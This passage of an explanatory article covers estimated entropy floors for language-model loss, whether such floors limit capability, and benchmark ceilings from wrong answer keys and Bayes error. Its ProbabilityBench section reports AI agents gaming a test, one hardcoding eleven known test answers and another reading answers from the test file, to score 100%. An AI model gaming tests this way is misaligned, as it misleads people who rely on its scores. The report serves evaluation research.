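| 2.27 billion | 0.235 | 0.196 |
| 29 billion | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.220 | 0.01 |

A prediction loss of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 99% on average. To do that on private code it has never seen, it would need to predict the variable names, comments and business decisions of programmers it knows nothing about. The formula probably fails well before the loss gets that low.

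Luo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for a limit near zero. A passage of 4,095 tokens almost never appears twice in a dataset, so only one token follows it there, and the measured entropy of the next token is zero. But this is the entropy of an existing record. If someone flips a coin once and writes down "heads", the record contains no uncertainty, yet the next flip is still 50–50. A model could reach zero loss on its training data by memorising it, but the scaling law describes prediction loss on new text.

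Farseer's better predictions show that the floor of 0.22 nats depends on the formula. But the best of the three larger runs was still 0.03 nats above that floor, so the experiments don't rule it out.

### How close the best models are

The most recent estimate for ordinary text comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They used web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them, and gave the models at most 1,024 tokens of context. They fitted one shared floor to 28 groups of models from several families, with a separate curve for each family. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats (0.458 bits) per byte.

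The fit did not include any of the very largest models, but the researchers measured several of them on the same pages. The lowest prediction loss was 0.334 nats (0.481 bits) per byte, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. This is 0.024 bits per byte above the fitted floor, or about 5% of the model's loss.

The fit is much less precise than this suggests. Floors between 0.260 and 0.352 nats per byte fitted almost as well. The top of that range can't be right, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already scored lower, so the researchers cut the range off at that model's 0.334. The cap comes from the best model available, and a better model would lower it. The bottom of the range, 0.375 bits, gives larger remaining gain factors (today's value divided by the floor):

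| Model | Bits per byte | Factor, floor of 0.458 | Factor, floor of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.527 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.509 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.491 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.481 | 1.05 | 1.28 |

On these figures, the best model's prediction loss could fall by between 0 and 22%. Even the lower floor holds only for contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 5,000 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues found that code lengths were still falling at that length. The figures do not measure how much a model's abilities would improve over the last few percent of that reduction.

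Averaging the predictions of several models gives a lower bound on the gap between loss and entropy, without assuming a value for the entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 9.7 billion weights from different random starting points and combined their predictions. The combined predictions had a loss 2.4% lower than the copies' average loss. Since the entropy is the same in each case, at least 2.4% of that average loss was divergence. Averaging would help a much larger model less, because in their data the copies disagree less as models grow.

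The floor depends on the test. In a separate study with only 512 bytes of context, the same group used a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 in that study, better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base at 0.682, which reverses their order on the 2026 pages.

Two models have already scored below one fitted floor. For some comparisons on C4, whose pages date from 2019, the researchers kept a floor of 0.437 nats per byte from an earlier fit. DeepSeek-V3-Base scores 0.430 on C4 and GLM-4.5-Base scores 0.417. Both may have trained on some of those pages, and a model that has memorised a text can score below the text's entropy. If memorisation doesn't explain the scores, the earlier floor was too high.

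## Whether a floor on loss caps what a model can do

A model's abilities can improve without a matching drop in its average loss, so the small gap between the best models and the estimated floor does not necessarily mean they have little room to improve. In the past two years, much of the visible progress has come from training that does not aim at predicting text.

### The argument from imitation

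A model trained only to predict text scores best when its probabilities match the true ones. A model at the floor would therefore write with the same mixture of insight and error as the people whose text it learned from, and more training of the same kind could not improve it. If 30% of the people who post an answer to some puzzle get it wrong, a model at the floor would also get it wrong 30% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would have a higher loss.

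The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) describes much of the work of predicting text as figuring out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make, and making them where that writer would. A prompt can narrow the range of likely writers, for instance by starting the text like an expert's textbook. On this argument, though, the best any prompt can get is what the experts would have written.

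### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used the idea of imitation to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". For example, if nobody can tell a model's software projects from those of expert programmers, even by running the code, the model can program.

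Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The odds start even. At each token, an ideal judge divides the probability that a human would have written it by the probability that the model would have, and multiplies the odds by the result. If a human wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the model's excess loss, which is its prediction loss minus the entropy. A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 has to collect ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so

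tokens needed ≈ 2.3 ÷ excess loss

Real judges don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people learn more slowly from each token than the ideal judge does, and so need more tokens by a constant factor, the slowdown.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, combines this with Hoffmann's scaling law. If developers divide C FLOP of training computation in the best way between model size and data, the law gives

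excess loss = 1,070 ÷ C^0.154 nats per token

With a slowdown of 10, the two formulas give these lengths:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Excess loss (nats) | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 0.14 | 17 | 170 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.067 | 34 | 340 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.033 | 70 | 700 |
| 4 × 10³⁴ | 0.005 | 460 | 4,600 |

Using a hundred times the computation only doubles the length of text that can fool the judge. The last row is for text roughly as long as a 4,000-word scientific paper. It would take 80 million times the computation of the largest known training run, which Liu estimates would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will not be just a scaled-up text predictor.

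The size of the slowdown is uncertain. An internal poll at Epoch, the institute where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, gave a median of 53, with most answers between 10 and 290. Liu estimated 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60–70% of the time. Liu's estimate assumes every bot was GPT-4, although the game also used other models.

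Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the method but doubted several of its assumptions. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, so it may be better to describe judges as sometimes misreading the evidence than as reading it slowly. The formula also assumes that evidence builds up steadily, but a model might look human nearly all the time and then reveal itself with one glaring error, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. Finally, it assumes that language is ergodic, meaning roughly that one long enough sample shows all its patterns, which may not hold for texts that contain new discoveries.

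Sempere also pointed out that researchers can find the floor, Hoffmann's 1.69 nats, only by fitting the rest of the curve. The method depends heavily on this value, because the formula for excess loss treats it as the true entropy. If the true entropy were 0.1 nats lower, the excess loss for this kind of model could never fall below 0.1 nats, however much computation went into it. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would then always detect the model within about 230 tokens.

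Even if every assumption holds, the result is only an upper bound on the computation needed. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a program can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, since it can play Go very well in a style that no human would use. The Direct Approach therefore gives one sufficient condition for human-level skill and sets no maximum on skill.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

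Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads the product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factor the number. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and write down what they saw, but a model predicting the results in their paper has to work them out from the description of the experiment.

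When a text gives a product of primes before the primes themselves, the product determines the primes except for their order, so they add almost nothing to the entropy. A model whose loss is at the floor would predict them, and so could factor numbers that no existing computer can. Matching human text perfectly would therefore take abilities that no human has, which is the opposite of the imitation argument's conclusion.

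Real models can't reach the floor on some text, because the entropy rate assumes a predictor with unlimited computation. A model with limited computation will always have some loss above the floor on the primes, for example. A fitted floor probably includes some text like this, which no model in the fit can predict but a better reasoner could.

Predicting ordinary text also requires reasoning. The writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the release of GPT-3 in 2020, that people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of other minds, so a model has to learn these to predict it well. Models learn spelling and common phrases first, and what remains is harder to learn. Gwern concludes that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable.

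Gwern had long found this argument unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists to pick up the faint signal of reasoning, or might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that neither had happened.

The essay put human predictors at about 0.7 bits per character, and suggested that a model that predicted every string as well as a person would understand everything the person did. The best models now average about 0.5 bits on ordinary web pages, yet even leading models fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The comparison is rough, since the human figure comes from other texts, but both results can be true because a model has learned far more names, quotations and standard phrases than any reader. Its average can therefore beat a person's while it still does worse on the few tokens that need careful thought.

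### How little a hard answer adds to the average

The essay illustrates how small these differences are with a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't match pronouns to names has to guess between "he" and "she". This adds one bit to its loss over a sentence of about 70 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character.

A harder example makes the gap wider. Suppose one token in 10,000 holds the answer to a difficult question, and training raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9. The model has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Its loss on that token falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats, and its average loss by

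4.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00045 nats

For a model with a loss of 1.94 nats, like DeepMind's Chinchilla, that is a drop of 0.02%, which anyone looking only at the average would miss.

A floor on average loss doesn't limit how well a model can do on questions with one right answer, because those questions have zero entropy. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a well-known sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that gives each group a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of which is excess loss.

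Arora and Goyal use the split between entropy and excess loss to explain why a small fall in loss can come with a large change in ability. Most of the loss is entropy, which never falls. By Hoffmann's formula, about 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats of loss are excess above that entropy. Ten times the weights and ten times the data would lower the total by only 6% but would halve the excess. Their theory assumes that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions follow its average excess loss. That seems reasonable for common skills such as matching pronouns, but less safe for rare ones, because a model can have a low average excess and still fail at one token in 10,000.

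The smallness of these numbers can also count against further progress. nost agreed that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but worried that the abilities people care about might sit in the very last sliver of loss above the entropy. Liu's formula shows what that would cost. The same gain of 0.00045 nats needs very different amounts of computation depending on how close the model already is to the floor:

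| Excess loss before the gain | Computation used so far (FLOP) | Computation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 nats | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 |
| 0.01 nats | 5 × 10³² | 1.35 |
| 0.001 nats | 1 × 10³⁹ | 49 |

At GPT-4's scale, 2% more computation is enough. But the formula doesn't predict which tokens will improve, so the extra computation may improve guesses at street names without helping on the hard question. If a skill appeared only once the excess loss fell to 0.00045 nats, the training run would need more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, hundreds of trillions of times the largest known run. nost adds that differences so small would be hard to tell from noise without much larger test sets.

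nost's own forecast in 2021 was that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. By the time the post came out, a few months after nost wrote it, its author no longer stood by all of it. Models have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, which makes the forecast hard to defend. But those models had a great deal of other training after they learned to predict text, so their success does not show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

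### Loss and test scores

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured whether test scores improve as loss falls in two families of open models, OPT with 125 million to 30 billion weights and Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the loss on the right answers fell by 31% from the smallest models to the largest. Accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On arithmetic, loss fell by a similar amount and accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

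The improvement in loss on MMLU may only mean that the models had learned to expect a letter at that point in the text, though Marín interprets the result as models growing confident in wrong answers. The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, so the typical probability on the right answer rose from about 5% to 12%. If the models had to name one of four letters, giving each letter 25% would have produced a loss of 1.39 nats, so even the largest models did worse than an even guess.

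The scores are also noisy, since a score of 20% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points. In another of the paper's experiments, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, apparently on a sample of 16 questions. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on models that were already old, and warns that the pattern may not hold for others. Later models answer most MMLU questions correctly. Still, the study shows that loss can fall by almost a third with no gain in accuracy, at least in a range where the models can't do the task at all.

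A larger study found that average loss is a mediocre predictor of test scores even when the scores do improve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the accuracy of models on 66 tasks during training. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve to each task, with average loss as the input. They compared it with a small neural network whose inputs were the model's accuracy in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens.

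The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. On MMLU, the curves were off by 3.6 points and always guessing the average accuracy from earlier training runs was off by 3.9, so knowing the loss hardly helped there. In predicting which of two training runs would end up better on a task, the network was right 77% of the time and the curves 64%.

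About 90% of this advantage came from using a more flexible model that had access to earlier accuracy, and about 10% came from using the losses on separate tokens, which averaging hides in the one-in-10,000 example. Averaging does discard useful information, but the larger problem in these tests was that no single curve links loss to skill on every task. All the tasks were multiple-choice or similar, and the language models tested had at most 12 billion weights.

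### Gains after pretraining

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Most developers then train the model further toward a different goal, so the floor on prediction loss does not apply to this later stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. If the reward is for correct answers, the best possible model always answers correctly, rather than making mistakes as often as people do. The model's loss on ordinary web text may rise during this training.

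In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an unusually clean test of whether a floor on loss caps what a model can do. It took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only had pretraining, and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a computer could check. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%, a 13-fold increase in the odds of a right answer. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3-Base is also not the best predictor of text, since its loss on recent web pages is about 10% higher than that of DeepSeek's later V4-Pro-Base.

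Models can also improve with no training at all, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when a different harness preserved its reasoning.

These results don't show what share of all recent progress came after pretraining. Measuring that would require test scores for each model at the end of pretraining, which companies rarely publish. The two stages also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. Some of the gain may also be ability that the model already had after pretraining but that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. As an early sign of this, nost pointed out that GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large on most of the tests in GPT-3's paper. BERT-Large is a 500th of GPT-3's size and had received extra training on each task.

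Tools and documents also help by supplying information that the prompt lacks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a ceiling for every task as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input removes. Suppose the right reply to a request carries 10 bits of uncertainty before anyone sees the request. The request removes 7 bits, the company's files would remove 2 more, and the last bit depends on the reader's taste. The ceiling is then 70% without the files and 90% with them. Majumdar calls the 20% difference the resolvable gap. The remaining 10% is the subjective gap, which no model or document can close.

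Proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 100%, because the question determines whether an answer is right. Factual questions and medical diagnoses can reach 100% in principle if the model can look things up or ask for more tests, but creative writing and open-ended advice can't. As evidence, Majumdar looked for benchmarks on which the best models' scores had bunched together. The scores had bunched near the maximum on the mathematics benchmarks and well below it on most of the writing benchmarks.

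Bunched scores could also mean that developers have put less effort into writing. The ceiling measures how well an output can match the particular text that someone else produced, which is narrower than quality. A model can't guess which poem a given poet wrote, but it might still write a better one. Like the entropy rate, the ceiling also ignores computation, so a task such as factoring a very large number can have a ceiling of 100% and still be out of reach.

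Majumdar also shows that small errors build up over a long output. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the task succeeds 37% of the time. A checker that catches nine mistakes in ten raises that to 90%. Such checks work well for code, because a test or a compiler finds most errors close to where they happen. They work badly for poetry, where the fault may lie in the poem as a whole. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. Models that reason at length before answering often correct earlier mistakes, so their errors may build up more slowly.

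Reinforcement learning also needs a check, because something has to decide which attempts earn the reward. Where no automatic test exists, developers rely on ratings from people or from another model, and a model trained this way learns to satisfy its raters. Its progress then depends on how well the raters can recognise work better than their own.

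## Wrong labels, ambiguous questions and the highest possible benchmark score

Even a perfect model can score below 100% on a benchmark, for three reasons. First, raters also decide which answers count as right, and they may put a wrong answer in the answer key. Second, a question may be ambiguous. If a handwritten digit is a 1 nine times in ten and a 7 otherwise, even the best possible reader will be wrong 10% of the time, which is called the Bayes error. Third, many benchmarks, especially in coding, use a program to mark answers, and it may reject correct work, for instance because it requires a function name that the task didn't specify.

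### What wrong answer keys do to a score

Suppose each question on a test offers K options, the key is wrong for a share ε of the questions, and a model picks the right option with probability a. Where the key is right, the model earns the mark with probability a. Where the key is wrong, the model earns the mark only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the same wrong option as the key. If its mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong options, then

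measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

With four options and 6% of the keys wrong, the scores of a perfect model and of one that is right 95% of the time are:

- Perfect model: 1 × 0.94 + 0 = 94%.
- 95% model: 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06/3 = 89.4%.

The perfect model still scores higher, by 4.6 points instead of 5. But it appears to get 6% of the questions wrong and the other model 10.6%, which is less than twice as many, even though the perfect model made no mistakes. By the same formula, a model that scores 93% on this test actually answers 98.9% of the questions correctly.

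All this assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the answer key. A model that shares a misconception with the person who wrote the key is marked correct when it gives the same wrong answer, and a model that had learned every mistake in the key could score 100%.

### What audits have found

An error rate of 6% is realistic. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Their algorithm flagged labels that trained models gave a low probability, and crowd workers found about half of these wrong. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of all labels in the test sets were wrong. The rate was about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs that researchers used for years to compare vision models.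 These estimates are minimums because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues re-checked 5,700 questions from the MMLU exam, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They found errors in about 6.5% of the questions overall, but in 57% of those on virology. Some of the faulty questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others were unclear or had more than one right answer, so the 6.5% can't be used directly in the formula.

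In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct fixes. That rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because faulty tests are most likely where models keep failing. The 82 problems are 16% of the set, so a model whose correct fixes failed all 82 could score at most 84%. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher, since a faulty test may still accept some correct fixes.

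In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and judged about 30% of its tasks broken. How far broken tasks lower the highest possible score depends on what is wrong with them. Tests that are too strict reject correct work, while tests that are too loose raise scores by accepting incorrect work.

The largest correction was to FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That rate is much higher than MMLU's, probably because few people can check the answer to a research-level problem. Some of the errors may not have changed an answer, so the highest possible score on the old version was not necessarily 58%. But the errors may have lowered earlier models' scores.

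### Estimating the Bayes error from neighbours

An audit can find wrong labels, but it can't determine how well the best possible model would do on ambiguous questions. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the recorded answer is yes, given the model's input. The best possible model picks the more likely answer, so its probability of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all the questions. Most datasets record only one answer to each question, which isn't enough to determine p.

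In 1967 Thomas Cover, who later ran the betting experiment on English text, and Peter Hart found a way around this. Their method gives each item the label of the most similar other item in the data. In an unlimited dataset, that neighbour is practically identical, so its label is a second independent draw from the same probabilities. For the ambiguous scrawl, two draws disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, while the Bayes error is 10%. In general, if the neighbour method has an error rate N, the Bayes error R satisfies

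(1 − √(1 − 2N)) ÷ 2 ≤ R ≤ N

An N of 18% therefore puts the Bayes error between 10% and 18%, but this is guaranteed only with unlimited data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so its nearest neighbour in a real dataset may be a quite different picture, which tends to make the estimate too high.

### Asking many people

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the lowest possible error rate more directly. They used the share of annotators who chose a label as p, then averaged the smaller of p and 1 − p across items. If 50 people label three pictures and split 50–0, 45–5 and 30–20, the smaller shares are 0%, 10% and 40%, which average to 16.7%. The method needs neither a trained model nor the pictures. With exact probabilities for 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of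 the time.

Too few annotators make a task look easier than it is. Suppose annotators are equally likely to give a picture either of two labels, so its Bayes error is 50%. The estimate of that error is the share of annotators who chose the less common label. Three annotators all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise split 2–1, which gives a third. The average estimate is 25%. With 50 annotators, it rises to 44%.

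The bias is much smaller for pictures that most people agree on. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of annotators for such pictures, but only to the square root of that number for close calls. For 10,000 pictures with 50 annotators each, the earlier guarantee allowed a bias of up to 56 percentage points, which is useless because the Bayes error of a yes-or-no task can't exceed 50%. The new guarantee allows at most 0.28 points if the Bayes error is at most 0.05%.

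Emotion labels are a harder case because people often disagree about them and datasets have few annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied a collection of short texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical correction for having so few annotators. The same classifier could therefore look far from the highest possible score or already at it. The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about 33% of this classifier's errors were unavoidable.

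Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error of predicting which papers ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept. They converted the reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and calculated a Bayes error of 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. At the 2023 rate, even an ideal predictor that knew the scores would get about one decision in 12 wrong. This assumes that the organisers decide as if at random, with each paper's chance of acceptance set by its scores.

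### A model that beat the estimated optimum

The same researchers grouped the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. In all four, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which is impossible if the estimates are right.

They first suspected that the model did well because some test pictures also appear in the training data. Its error rose slightly when the duplicates were replaced and much more on a newly collected test set. The model may therefore have overfitted somewhat, but it still beat the estimate on the new pictures.

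The better explanation was that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The creators of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for terms such as "cat", shrunk the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, and asked people only to remove mistakes. For the Bayes-error estimate, about 50 annotators per picture saw only the shrunken version and had to choose among ten categories. They were less certain, which raised the estimated error.

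For a fair comparison, Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels at random from the annotators' answers. Even a perfect model then has a 20% chance of being marked wrong on a picture that 80% of annotators call an animal. With these labels, the Vision Transformer's error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

When annotators are unsure what a tiny picture shows, a model trained on tens of thousands of examples may still be able to tell. Disagreement between annotators therefore limits a model's score only if the test's right answer is whatever such people would say. If the right answer is a fact about the original photograph, a model can be more accurate than the annotators.

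Ushio and colleagues corrected the estimate by using the original labels to recalibrate the annotators' shares. Their method, isotonic calibration, sorts the pictures by the share of annotators who said "animal", then finds the probabilities that best fit the recorded labels without ever falling along the list. Here is an invented example with six pictures:

| Annotators who said "animal" | Recorded label | Calibrated probability of "animal" | Error estimate before | Error estimate after |
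|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | vehicle | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | vehicle | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 35% | animal | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 60% | vehicle | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | animal | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | animal | 100% | 10% | 0% |

The average falls from 24% to 17%. The third and fourth pictures are in the wrong order, so the method gives both the same probability. It now matters only whether the annotators rank the pictures correctly, not what exact percentages they give. On CIFAR-10, the method produced a much lower and more plausible estimate.

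Calibrated predictions alone aren't enough to estimate the Bayes error. If a dataset is half cats and half trucks, all easy to tell apart, a model that gives every picture a 50% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions put the Bayes error at 50% when the true value is zero.

### Tests with a known optimum

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did not need an estimate in *ProbabilityBench* because they invented the worlds that their questions describe. They wrote the rules that generate each case, hid some of the information, and calculated the exact probability of each answer from the rest.

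In one of these worlds, an AI worker files reports under a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time it secretly overwrites one letter, at a position that depends on the type of report, with a letter from a confidential tag. The model sees the identifier and the letter from the tag and has to predict whether the worker inserted that letter. If the letter isn't at that position, the answer is no. If it is, it may be there by chance, which happens in 1/2 × 1/26 = 1.9% of all reports. Nothing in the report distinguishes these coincidences from real leaks, so the Bayes error is 1.9%. Across all the worlds and settings, the Bayes error ranges from 1.9% to 16.7%.

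The researchers asked AI agents to write programs that answer the questions. One agent saw only 50 training examples, worked out the rule for the positions, and scored 97.8% on 500 test cases. The best possible rule would score 98.1% on average. Another agent also had the test answers. Its program applied the same rule but added a list of eleven identifiers in which the letter had appeared by chance, and it scored 100%. A program that followed the best possible rule without the answers would score 100% by luck about once in 16,000 tests.

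The second program was the worse predictor. On its eleven exceptions it answered "no leak" although a leak was 26 times as likely. Its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.2%, below the optimum of 98.2% for those cases. In another world, an agent's program read the answers from the test file and also scored 100%, but its score fell to 83.8% when the researchers removed the file. Removing the file did not expose the program with eleven exceptions, because that program already contained its answers.

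Because the optimum was known, Dai and colleagues could also test the nearest-neighbour method. In the two worlds where they tried it, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 samples. A good model could therefore have appeared to beat the optimum without cheating.

Researchers can test an estimator of Bayes error on real data by flipping some labels on purpose. If a yes-or-no task has a Bayes error of 2% and they flip 10% of the labels at random, the Bayes error becomes 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.10 = 11.6%, and a good estimate should rise to match. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extended this check to two other measures of accuracy that are more useful when one answer is rare.

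### What a score above the ceiling can mean

A score above the apparent ceiling may mean that the model has memorised answers. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good fix. The obvious check is to test the model on new questions of the same kind, though its score may also fall because the new questions are harder.

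Some benchmarks now deliberately limit the score a model can expect without memorising the answers, to make memorisation detectable. Dai and colleagues describe one, CapBencher, which randomly chooses one of several valid answers to each question as the key. If each question has two equally good answers, a model that has never seen the key can expect to score at most 50%, so a score well above that on a long test suggests that the key has leaked.

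A model can also learn the annotators' habits without having seen the test. If the same people label the training and test data and always mistake one species of bird for another, a model that copies the mistake scores higher than one that identifies the birds correctly. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in ImageNet, where larger networks reproduced the systematic labelling errors more closely. They calculated that if the test set contained only modestly more of these mislabelled pictures, a small network would beat a larger one on the corrected labels.

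The estimate of the ceiling may also be wrong, as it was for CIFAR-10. Some of Inoshita's estimates implied that 103% of a classifier's errors were unavoidable, which is impossible. Under Inoshita's procedure, a classifier that beats its estimated ceiling is therefore a warning of a bad estimate, leaked annotations or a mismatch between how the classifier and the ceiling were scored, not evidence of superhuman performance. As a safeguard, the procedure uses one group of annotators to set the ceiling and a different group to score the classifier.

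### What relabelling can fix

Correcting wrong keys reduces ε in the formula. If an audit cuts the share of wrong keys from 6% to 1%, the highest possible score rises from 94% to 99%. Repairing tests that reject correct work has the same effect.

Relabelling can't do this for an ambiguous question. If a thousand more people look at the scrawl, about 900 will still read it as a 1. The extra labels make the estimate of the ceiling more precise, but the ceiling stays at 90%. A model could score 100% if the test used the majority's reading as the right answer, but the question would then be what most readers think rather than what the writer meant. Inoshita therefore keeps these two ways of scoring separate.

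Only more information can reduce real ambiguity. Dai and colleagues simulated credit reports for predicting whether a company will default. Showing the model two hidden facts about the company's finances lowers the Bayes error from 16.7% to 2.6%.

A label that looks wrong is sometimes the answer to a different question. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar V, 2026) labelled 18,485 pauses in Tamil telephone calls to train voice assistants to recognise when a caller has finished. At first, a rule marked a caller as unfinished if the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript. A listener who heard 197 clips without seeing the labels agreed with only 44% of these "unfinished" labels. The rule tested whether the caller went on talking, while the listener judged whether the sentence was complete. The answers differ when a caller ends one sentence and starts another. Once the question was clear,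 an AI model that listened to the audio changed 53% of the "unfinished" labels.

Santhoshkumar V then estimated the ceiling that the remaining label errors set. For 62.3% of the test clips, two independent clues in the recordings agreed about whether the caller had finished, and about 99.3% of those labels were right. For the other 37.7%, the figure was 93.5%. The ceiling is the weighted average:

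0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The estimate is based on one listener and 197 clips, and three of the listener's judgments turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from the model, not the labels.
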